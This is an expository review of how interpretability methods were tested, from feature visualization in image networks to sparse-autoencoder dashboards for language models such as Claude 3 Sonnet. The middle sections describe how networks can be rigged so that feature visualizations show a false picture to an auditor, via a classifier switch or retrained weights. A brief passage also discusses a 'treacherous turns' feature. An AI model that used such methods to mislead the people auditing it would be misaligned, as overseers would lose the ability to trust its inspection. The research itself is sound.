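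Borowski and colleagues also compared channels that *Feature Visualization* had picked out as especially interpretable with channels chosen at random. People did slightly better on the selected channels, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that synthesized images are useful only for the units that researchers choose to publish, although ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

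One objection is that the test favored photographs. The examples and the correct answer both came from the top of the same ranking, so a volunteer could match similar scenes without knowing what the channel detects. If every example showed a bird on a branch, looking for another branch would work as well as looking for another bird. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to explain how a network treats natural images, which is a good reason to test with photographs but doesn't address the matching problem. The experiment also rarely required volunteers to distinguish what causes a channel to respond from what merely accompanies the cause, and helping people make that distinction was supposed to be the advantage of optimized images.

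### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed the next experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, partly in response to comments from reviewers and audiences. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, one with a gray or colored square placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other with the square placed where it reduced the activation least. Volunteers had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if the unit responds to a bird in the photograph, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the bird is visible.

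The researchers recruited 50 online volunteers for each of five conditions:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesized images | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% to 67% |

Volunteers scored 68% with synthesized images, according to the abstract. These images helped a little compared with no examples, but not noticeably more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the volunteers, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

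People could also do fairly well without knowing anything about the unit. They would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the one whose square hid the less varied part of the photograph.

The result is a serious problem for the claim that synthesized images give people special insight into causes, because the test was designed to detect such insight. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of picture are equally good, since the margin of error for synthesized images was about four points and the study could have missed a small advantage. A square of fixed size also may not cover exactly what the unit responds to. Scores varied a great deal between units, and people did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, so an average of 67% can include some units that people understand well and many that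 they barely understand.

### Older and newer networks

Both studies tested only GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first task with nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, against GoogLeNet's 6.8 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images. The researchers had reason to expect that larger networks might be easier to interpret, because networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's, and a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several features. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of the answers passed their quality checks.

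None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. For every network, people answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs and less often with synthesized images. The comparison is less certain for synthesized images, because researchers had developed the usual settings by looking at pictures of GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues automated the choice of the main settings for each network, but took other choices from the older work. They made no synthesized images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted method.

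At first, volunteers compared photographs from the two ends of a unit's activation range. The most important result came when the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks. The more strongly activating photograph was still around the 99th percentile, so only about one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesized images.

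The unit could respond to something different at lower activations, which would make the examples irrelevant. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations formed one smooth peak with a gradually thinning tail, without a separate cluster of high activations. That makes an abrupt change of function less likely, but it doesn't exclude a gradual one. Either way, the earlier scores of 80% or 90% apply to a very small part of what a unit does, which agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that little of a channel's effect comes from its most activating images.

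### A donut in place of a feather

These studies assumed that the picture of a unit is related to its normal behavior. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which the two are unrelated. In one, a unit in GoogLeNet's last layer responds to photographs of feathers, but feature visualization produces a picture of a donut.

Activation maximization starts from noise and never produces anything that a computer would mistake for a photograph. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did correctly 99.49% of the time, and used it as a switch. Let F be the activation of the original feather unit and D that of a donut unit. Let E be 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthesized image, and let k be a number larger than any activation. The new unit computes

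A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

With k = 100, it works as follows for some invented activations:

| Input | D | F | E | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 2 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Photograph of a donut | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthesized image, partly optimized | 60 | 5 | 0 | 60 |

"Don't Trust Your Eyes" (Geirhos et al., 2023) showed that a network can be altered so that a unit's picture is misleading. The altered unit responded to photographs as before, but it responded to synthesized images like a different unit, one whose picture was a donut. A program that synthesized an image to maximize the altered unit's activation therefore made a donut. Applying this change to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer gave each unit another unit's picture, yet the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When the donut unit was replaced with a filter containing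 a copy of the Mona Lisa, the program made an image resembling the painting.

A second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that synthesized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50. The added units stay at zero for every activation that photographs produce and take over above that level. The pictures synthesized for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

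Nobody had suggested that ordinary networks contain such circuits, and anyone who inspected the network's structure would find the extra parts. Geirhos and colleagues said the chance to use the trick might be rare, but they were concerned about a company that wanted to hide something from an auditor, because other researchers had proposed feature visualization as an auditing tool.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that the pictures could be manipulated without adding parts to the network. The researchers retrained the network's weights so that gradient ascent, starting from noise, leads to a picture of their choice, while the unit's responses to photographs stay largely the same. In larger networks, the result sometimes had only the colors, textures or general layout of the chosen picture. They also described a defense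 that recovers what the unit responds to. An auditor who knows about the trick may therefore be able to detect it, but one who relies on the pictures alone could accept a false explanation.

### Different paths through an ordinary network

The altered networks process photographs and synthesized images along separate paths. Geirhos and colleagues next asked whether an unaltered network does something similar. They made ten pictures for each of ten output units in GoogLeNet and recorded the activations that these pictures caused in every layer. They did the same with photographs and calculated rank correlations between the activations. For each layer, they then put the result on a scale:

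similarity = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_different is the average for photographs of different classes, and s_picture is the average for a photograph and a synthesized picture of the same class. If these are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the similarity is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the network processes a synthesized picture of a cat and a photograph of a cat as similarly as it processes two photographs of cats. A score of 0 would mean that it processes them only as similarly as a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a pizza.

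The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Being somewhat unlike the training images is not enough to explain the synthesized pictures' low scores. The researchers recalculated the two reference values with other collections of photographs, one of which contained no objects from ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections still resembled one another much more than the synthesized pictures resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

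This is the best evidence that synthesized images can reach a high activation by an unusual route. The researchers drew a broader conclusion, writing that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images." But they had tested one network, one method of making pictures and the output units of ten classes. Their comparison also seems to have matched activations position by position. Synthesized pictures often repeat an object across the whole image, so they might score low even if they activate the right channels, because the positions differ. Comparing each channel's average activation would show how much this matters.

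The researchers also acknowledged that a picture can pass the test and still mislead. If every photograph of a cow in a training set shows it on grass, a picture of a cow on grass will resemble those photographs in every layer, even if the unit responds only to the grass.

### What the highest point can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better method could ever be reliable. They assumed an ideal version of feature visualization that finds the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations and reports both activations exactly. They then asked whether someone could use this information to predict the unit's activation for any other input.

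In an example with a single pixel, two units both have an activation of 0 when the pixel is black and 10 when it is white. The first stays at 0 until the pixel is halfway to white, then rises steadily to 10. The second rises steadily to 10 by the halfway point and stays there. Their ideal pictures are identical, but at medium gray the first has an activation of 0 and the second has an activation of 10. Anyone who predicts from the pictures has to give the same answer for both units, so the prediction will be wrong by at least 5 for one of them.

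An error of 5 is no better than one could achieve by always guessing the midpoint. The researchers' first theorem generalizes this. For any rule for making predictions and any unit f, there is a unit f′ with the same ideal pictures for which, at some input, the prediction is wrong by at least

(f′_max − f′_min) / 2

Here f′_max and f′_min are the highest and lowest activations of f′. The theorem applies to neural networks in general, even to units whose activation can only rise as each pixel gets brighter. A second theorem states that the pictures can't guarantee a correct answer even when the question is only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Predictions are always reliable only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a linear function of one input. A strict enough limit on how quickly the activation can change also helps prediction.

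Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorems are compatible with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. The theorems show that for every unit someone predicts correctly, another possible unit has the same pictures, but the same prediction would be wrong for it. They don't establish how often training produces such units. People's guesses about how a unit responds between the extremes may be right for most units that networks actually learn, but the researchers leave this as an open problem.

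The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee, but they don't settle how useful the pictures are in practice. They also give no reason to prefer photographs to synthesized images. The researchers point out that the same reasoning applies to top-activating examples, since two units can share their top five or ten images and respond differently to all others.

Researchers found weak evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they measured how sharply the gradient's direction turned between the first steps of optimization. People had done better on units with smaller turns, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure of simplicity showed no relationship with people's performance.

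### Pictures that drove neurons in monkeys

The strongest results in favor of synthesized images came from neuroscience. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network to model neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system in monkeys. They used the model to synthesize images meant to make particular groups of neurons fire strongly, then showed these images to the monkeys. The neurons fired more than they did for natural images. The researchers also partly succeeded at the harder task of making one group fire while keeping others quiet.

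The same year, Ponce and colleagues described a related experiment in *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network*. A program created images with an image generator, measured how strongly a monkey's neurons responded, and kept and varied those that drew the strongest responses. This method did not need a model of the neurons. The resulting images also drove many neurons more strongly than natural images did.

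The images in the V4 experiment were predictions that could easily have failed. If the model had responded to them only because of some peculiarity of artificial networks, there would have been no reason to expect a monkey's neurons to respond. The neurons did respond, which is good evidence that synthesized images can capture something real about what activates a neuron. But the experiments tested whether an image activates a neuron strongly, which is the weakest claim people draw from such pictures. They don't show how a neuron behaves at ordinary levels of activity, or whether a person can tell from the image what the neuron responds to.

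### Pictures as sources of hypotheses

Defenders of the pictures can accept most of these results. They treat a picture as a source of hypotheses about what a unit detects, which other experiments then test. Borowski and colleagues call this the "natural science" approach and associate it with Olah's group. Its supporters study one network at length and make empirical claims that stand until someone falsifies them.

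The work on curve detectors is the best example of other tests confirming what pictures had suggested. Another is the finding that adding a baseball to a photo of a whale made a network classify the whale as a shark. Because the final evidence in both cases came from those other tests, faults in the pictures would not have affected the conclusions.

Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar position, although they titled their paper "Don't trust your eyes". They recommended feature visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming what it does, and advised researchers to look at real images as well.

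The defense is convincing for researchers who test their guesses, but weaker when an article stops at the picture, as many do. A method for suggesting hypotheses should suggest good ones more often than the alternatives do, and none of these experiments measured that. The prediction studies come closest, and they indicate that photographs would give people a better first guess than synthesized images about how a unit responds to photographs. Synthesized images might still be better at suggesting things that no photograph in the collection shows, but finding out would require comparing how many hypotheses from each source survive testing.

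A misleading picture can also waste time or keep a researcher from thinking of the right explanation. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos granted that pictures of individual units may help build intuition. They warned that these pictures also encourage people to assume that a picture shows how the unit behaves in general, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

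### What later papers adopted

Researchers clearly changed how they evaluate heatmaps. A year after Adebayo and colleagues published their tests, another group named its paper *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). *SUNY* (2023) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which each introduced a new method, also report what happens to the heatmaps when the weights are random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* teaches the test to students as the "bare minimum requirement" for an explanation method.

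These papers show that the test became familiar, but not how many researchers skip it. In most of the papers, researchers tested their own method and reported that it passed. A method that passes on one network may fail on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the test to networks that locate objects in a scene and found that the results depended more on the network than on the method.

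For synthesized images, the clearest change is that some researchers began to test new methods on people. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for large modern networks, where the 2017 method tends to produce unreadable noise. Like the 2017 method, the new one represents an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. It fixes the strengths at their average values in ImageNet photographs and changes only the positions, so an image can contain no more fine detail than a typical photograph. This constraint is still a regularizer, but a much weaker one than an image generator.

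In a test of the new pictures, 174 people did a version of the task in which part of a photograph is covered. People who saw the new pictures did significantly better than those who saw pictures made with the 2017 method. The 2017 pictures gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures. All the units tested were output units, and people found those of a vision transformer harder to understand than those of two older types of network.

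Fel and colleagues also measured how closely their pictures resembled photographs, and acknowledged that a realistic picture doesn't necessarily explain the network. A picture may even have to look unnatural to show that a network relies on something it shouldn't.

Borowski and colleagues had asked the makers of new methods to do better than ordinary photographs. Fel and colleagues cited Borowski's result, and their website shows patches of real photographs next to the synthesized images. But no one in their experiment saw photographs as examples, so it can't show whether the new pictures do better than photographs.

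## 2022–2024: feature dashboards for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts how the text will continue. Researchers could not easily reuse activation maximization to picture the parts of such a model, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no token halfway between "bridge" and "tunnel". A program can optimize the list of numbers that the model converts each token into, but the result usually matches no real token. A search through real tokens can end in a string of unrelated words, which can't be smoothed into a sentence the way a noisy image can be blurred. So for language models, researchers mostly went back to selecting real examples.

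Researchers also stopped making pictures of single units. Many units in image classifiers respond to unrelated things, and units with one clear meaning seemed to be even rarer in large language models.

### Five features in two units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units because each feature is a direction across many units. A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

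In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to store five invented features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

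Features A to E are arranged in order around the circle. The network reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend in that feature's direction.

| Features present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is present, the network can subtract a little from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only A. When A and C are both present, the highest reading is for B, which is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Superposition can also make pictures of units confusing, since each of the two units here responds to several of the five features.

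These networks were tiny and the features were artificial. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of what they found would carry over to real networks.

### What the sparsity term does

To find directions that might correspond to features, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, where Chris Olah leads the interpretability team, used sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues trained one on a language model with a single layer of 512 units and looked most closely at a set of 4,096 features.

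Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one token. The autoencoder rewrites it as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is a number that says how active the feature is (zero or more), and b is a constant list. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

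Suppose two units often have the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could use one feature for each unit, both active at 1, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single feature along the diagonal, active at 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so the sparsity term favors the diagonal. The autoencoder finds recurring combinations of units in this way. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, so that making the directions longer and the activations smaller doesn't reduce it.

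The sparsity term also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate activations. With λ = 0.2, the total loss is lowest when the diagonal feature is active at 1.31, not 1.41. And if two separate properties nearly always occur together, one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two, even if the model processes them separately. The objective favors compact descriptions, which researchers hope are also meaningful.

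### Reading a dashboard

Bricken and colleagues published a page for every feature. One of their best-studied features responds to Arabic script, a convenient example because a program can recognize the script from its characters. The table shows what each panel contributes to the four claims a viewer might make about the feature.

| Panel | What it shows | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | Excerpts in Arabic script, colored by the activation at each token | Some input drives the feature strongly |
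| Samples from lower intervals | Excerpts that activate the feature less, with more exceptions | Selectivity |
| Histogram | How many tokens produce each level of activation | Selectivity, but only if someone also checks what the tokens are |
| Promoted words | Tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next | Use, approximately |
| Underlines | Tokens whose prediction changes when a program sets the feature to zero | Use, in those excerpts |
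| Label | "Arabic script" | None, since it is a guess based on the other panels |

The samples from lower intervals are an important improvement on a row of nine photographs, which can hide a unit's other meanings.

The histogram shows what share of the tokens at each activation level were Arabic. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The share ranges from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest, and even 25% is about 190 times the share expected by chance. This is much better evidence of selectivity than Google had for its cat neuron in 2012, because the researchers measured selectivity on ordinary text and not on a test set that was one-third cats.

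To find the promoted words, a program passes the feature's direction through the remaining weights to score every token in the vocabulary. For this feature, tokens that form Arabic characters score highest. But the scores may be too small to matter, or other features may outweigh them, so Bricken and colleagues also removed the feature and ran the model again. In one excerpt, this made the predictions of all the Arabic tokens worse and the prediction of a period better, which is direct evidence that the model uses the feature. Calculating the promoted words is more reliable here than in a large model, where many more layers separate the feature from the output.

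No panel measures sensitivity, or how reliably the feature activates on Arabic script, so Bricken and colleagues tested it separately. They found that the feature often stays off for the Arabic prefix "al-", where another feature activates instead. Several features respond to Arabic script, so a viewer would be wrong to take this one for the model's only detector of it.

They had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyze. To find out about typical features, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and units without knowing which were which. On a scale that went up to 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for units, which means he could not form a hypothesis about a typical unit. The comparison is strong because the samples came from the whole range of activations, but it rests on the judgment of one person who worked on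 the project.

Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the features came only from patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomized weights to test heatmaps. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would, but they judged this by looking at the dashboards.

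### Checks on a commercial model

In May 2024 Anthropic reported applying the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three autoencoders for the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. The features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, so up to 35% of it may not appear on any dashboard.

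The number of features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest of three autoencoders corresponds to two features in the next and eleven in the largest. A dashboard therefore shows one of several possible ways to divide up what the model represents.

A simple program can recognize Arabic script but not a discussion of brain science. Templeton and colleagues therefore used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well texts matched a feature's label. They tested four features, with about 1,000 activations of each. The texts all matched well at high activations, but the match got worse at lower ones. For example, the feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

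The researchers acknowledged that the four features were not a representative sample. They also compared 100 random features with 100 random units and found the features significantly easier to interpret.

They were not very worried about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behavior most. This is reasonable for a single text, but over many texts weak activations may matter more because there are so many of them, as Oikarinen and Weng found for an image classifier. Bricken and colleagues had dealt with this for the Arabic feature by weighting each activation by its strength, and most of the total still came from Arabic text.

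Sensitivity was harder to measure. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature every time. This tested sensitivity, but only on a few sentences that name the bridge outright. The researchers left further measurement of sensitivity for later work.

### Turning features up

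Templeton and colleagues steered the model to test whether it uses its features. They fixed one feature at a chosen activation at every token, left unchanged the part of the activations that the features did not explain, and generated text with the model.

The researchers' most careful example is a feature for errors in computer code. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on typos in English prose. When they turned it up on code without a bug, the model produced a false error message. Turning it down on code with a bug made the model predict the output of the correct code. These results could easily have been different, because the researchers had based the label on the texts that activate the feature, not on its effects.

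Steering usually required activations that never occur in normal use. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times the highest activation they had seen in the autoencoder's training data. The objection to synthesized images that drive a unit far outside its usual range also applies here. They suspected that they needed such high settings because they changed only one feature and left off the related features that would normally accompany it. Even if they are right, steering this strongly shows what the direction can do to the output but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary text.

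Removing a feature at its ordinary activation tests more directly whether it matters to the answer. In two examples, the researchers compared how active each feature was with how much the answer changed when they removed it. The correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.81 for an estimate based on gradients. Two examples are few, but they suggest that the most brightly colored features on a page are often not the ones that matter most to the answer.

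The researchers also compared steering with features to a simpler method. They took the average activations for one or two texts that contained a concept, subtracted those for texts that didn't, and added the difference to the model's activations. Steering with features worked in all seven cases, and the simpler method worked in two. But the researchers had chosen the seven cases because steering with features had already worked in them, and they noted that the simpler method might do as well with more texts.

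"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) also acknowledged larger problems. The researchers had no independent measure of whether an autoencoder had found the right features. Claude could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. They thought that finding every feature with their method would take more computing power than training the model had, and they questioned whether finding every feature was "even the right frame."

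### Features with alarming names

Some features had labels such as "Secrecy or discreetness" and "Developing biological weapons". Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to make too much of them, because representing lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many novels, for example, will have some representation of betrayal.

The label can also make a feature seem more alarming. The main text calls one feature "Treacherous turns", a phrase AI safety researchers use for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The top-activating texts shown are about more ordinary things, such as a company that introduces ads once it dominates its market and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise. A list at the end of the paper labels the same feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which also fits the texts but doesn't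 suggest a dangerous machine.

### Golden Gate Claude

When the researchers turned up the bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic let the public try this version of the model for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that if asked how to spend $10, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

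The programmer Simon Willison (2024) called Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird". He posted a recipe in which the model explained how to pour melted chocolate over the bridge, with dry roasted peanuts for extra crunch. UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) reports that a researcher presented some of the model's answers to Claude 3 Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient. The diagnosis included confabulation and a tendency to keep returning to the bridge. The post describes the episode as a reminder that such models are "biased, manipulable" and built by companies with interests of their own.

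Anthropic said that the demonstration was meant to let people see the impact of its research. It said it had not told the model to pretend to be a bridge, and called the method "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The paper contained evidence for this mechanism, but users could not have confirmed it by chatting, because a model with hidden instructions to talk about the bridge might have given similar answers.

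The demonstration showed a feature changing a model's behavior in conversation, which no dashboard can show. It did not show whether the feature activates only for the bridge, or how much the model normally uses it. The feature was also the most entertaining of millions, and not all the others would have worked as well.

### A map, a brain scan and a candle

Anthropic's summary for the public, "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", described the features as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states. It said that steering validated the idea that features shape behavior rather than merely accompany concepts in the text. It also said the features were a small subset of what the model had learned and that having them "doesn't tell us how it uses them".

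Reporters mostly took up the comparisons with minds and brains:

- Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) said that researchers could now adjust the model's "dials" directly.
- Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, a TIME article, described "essentially scanning the 'brain' of an AI model".
- VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* treated steering as a kind of deception.
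- Gizmodo relayed an account in which a set of active neurons indicated that Claude was "thinking" about the bridge.
- The Decoder's *Anthropic shines a candle into the AI black box* had a more modest headline.

Anthropic had encouraged the comparison with brain scans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Perrigo that the team was starting to make progress toward an X-ray or MRI of a model. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* also compares the company's method to MRI and EEG. The autoencoders covered only part of one layer, but the comparison suggests a picture of a whole brain with nothing large missing.

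The New York Times, which had publicized Google's cat neuron in 2012, also covered this work. Roose (2024), in *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, wrote that the researchers had announced "what they called a major breakthrough". Anthropic's summary describes the work more modestly, as "a significant advance". The Hard Fork podcast episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024) applied the phrase "major breakthrough" to the bridge experiment itself.

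Roose also wrote that one feature was active "whenever Claude was asked to talk about San Francisco". This claim concerns the feature's sensitivity, which the researchers had said they could not yet measure well. The paper's results make the claim unlikely, at least for the largest autoencoder, in which San Francisco is split across eleven features.

Readers in 2024 learned more about the limits of the research than readers in 2012 had. Axios and Perrigo both reported that the features found were a fraction of the total and that finding the rest would cost more than training the model. VentureBeat also said the work was early, but it compared the millions of features found with "billions" in the largest models, although the paper gave no estimate of the total. Axios, Perrigo and Anthropic's own announcements didn't mention that the researchers had set the bridge feature to ten times its highest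 recorded activation. Without this detail, a reader might assume that the feature reaches the same level when the model runs normally.

### Dashboards for everyone

Other companies soon published their own dashboards. In June 2024, OpenAI released a viewer for features from GPT-4. According to a note in the viewer, which Willison quoted, only 65,536 features were available, and the texts came from The Pile, a public collection, rather than OpenAI's training data.

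Anthropic's pages also used excerpts from public texts. The excerpts that most strongly activate one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet come from interviews and scripts, with speakers such as "Host" and "Secretary". The feature also activates reliably when someone chats with Claude. When Templeton and colleagues turned it down, the model dropped its assistant manner and answered more like a person. Nobody could have learned this from the excerpts alone, because the public texts contained no conversations with Claude.

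The website Neuronpedia made dashboards for many models available in one place. Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for two of its open models in July 2024, under the name Gemma Scope, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a guided tour on the site for beginners. Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version in December 2025 and compared it to a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about". OpenAI had already used the same comparison to name its website for image classifiers.

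### Labels written by language models

Nobody could write labels for millions of features by hand, so researchers had language models do it. The research group EleutherAI published a method and its costs in July 2024. A program collects texts that activate a feature, marks the tokens where the feature is active, and prompts a language model to describe what the texts have in common. Labeling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an older model, would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

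To score a label, the program gives it to a second model along with a mixture of new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random. The second model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, so the model will wrongly pick texts such as "bus stop". It will miss the texts with "won't" if the label is "stop after don't", which is too narrow. The test is fair because the label is the only information the second model gets about the feature. However, if the random texts rarely contain "stop", the broad label will still score well.

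EleutherAI found that labels based only on the top-activating texts were too narrow, and that labels based on texts from the whole range of activations predicted new activations better. Even these labels fitted weak activations less well than strong ones.

The group also had a model write ten texts to match each label and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature. The model may have written poor examples, or the labels may have left out necessary context. In either case, a reader who relied on the label would have expected the feature to activate.

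Some features can't be sensibly labeled from the texts that activate them. One activated on a jumble of prepositions and punctuation marks but promoted the words "she", "her" and "herself". The labeling model could not produce a sensible label until it was given the promoted words. This feature is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by the texts that activate it, and a page showing only its top-activating texts would have made it look meaningless.

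### Maps of features

Both of Anthropic's papers come with maps that look a lot like activation atlases. Shan Carter, who had worked on the atlases at Distill, also made the 2023 maps, again using UMAP. Each point in the newer maps represents one feature instead of an average of many activations, and a written label replaces the synthesized image, so readers don't have to wonder whether a picture blends two kinds of activation. But a rare feature takes up as much room as a common one, so the map doesn't show what the model represents most often.

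Templeton and colleagues also improved on the atlases by using the angle between two features' directions in the original space to measure their similarity, so their lists of neighbors do not depend on how UMAP flattened that space. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the bridge feature, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away, and tourist attractions in other countries further still.

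Anthropic's summary lists breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22" among the neighbors of a feature for inner conflict. It concludes that the model organizes concepts somewhat as people do, and adds that this "might be the origin" of Claude's talent for analogies. The first claim has some support, though people chose which neighborhoods to show. The second is a guess. The features for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge may be close together simply because people often write about both in the same paragraph, and nobody tested whether changing the distances between features made Claude's analogies worse.

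### A joke about random features

Researchers knew they might be choosing the features that made the best stories. On April Fools' Day in 2024, some of them posted a parody that pretended to interpret a random selection of features. In the parody, one feature responded to events that *The Simpsons* had predicted, and another's activations spelled out a message in Morse code. Three others responded to criticism of the effective altruism movement, criticism of that criticism, and criticism of the criticism of the criticism.

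One joke in the post was about a DNA feature that at first made no sense. The researchers showed more and more of the text around each excerpt until they could announce that the feature responded to the DNA of Japanese brown rats. They also promised that they had taken care not to read tea leaves. Anyone who keeps adjusting a dashboard until a pattern appears may end up with an equally precise and unfounded label.

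The parody is good evidence that people who worked with dashboards recognized the problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem misled them. Bricken and colleagues had already called their detailed examples "cherry-picked" and let visitors sort the features at random, and Templeton and colleagues had linked each of their features to a larger random sample of its activations. A skeptical reader could use the random sorting and samples to check the selection. But someone who saw only the bridge example, in the paper or in the news, could not tell what a typical feature looked like.

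## 2021–2026: experiments that tested the dashboards

Suppose a feature in a language model is active on 10,000 of the words in a large collection of text, and the 500 that activate it most strongly are the only ones about bridges. A dashboard with the top 20 examples will show 20 words about bridges, and almost anyone would label the feature "bridges", even though only 5% of the words that activate it are about bridges. A random sample of 20 of the 10,000 words would include one about bridges on average, and 36% of the time it would include none.

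The label may still be reasonable when judged by total activation instead of word count. Suppose the feature's activation averages 8 on the bridge words and 0.4 on the others. The bridge words then contribute 4,000 to its total activation and the others 3,800, so the bridge words account for 51%. Which measure is better depends on how much the weak activations affect the model's output.

### One unit, several meanings

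Before dashboards became common, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) described a related problem. The paper examined the sentences that most strongly activated units of BERT, a language model from Google. A unit's top sentences could share an obvious pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another, so someone who had only the first dataset would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

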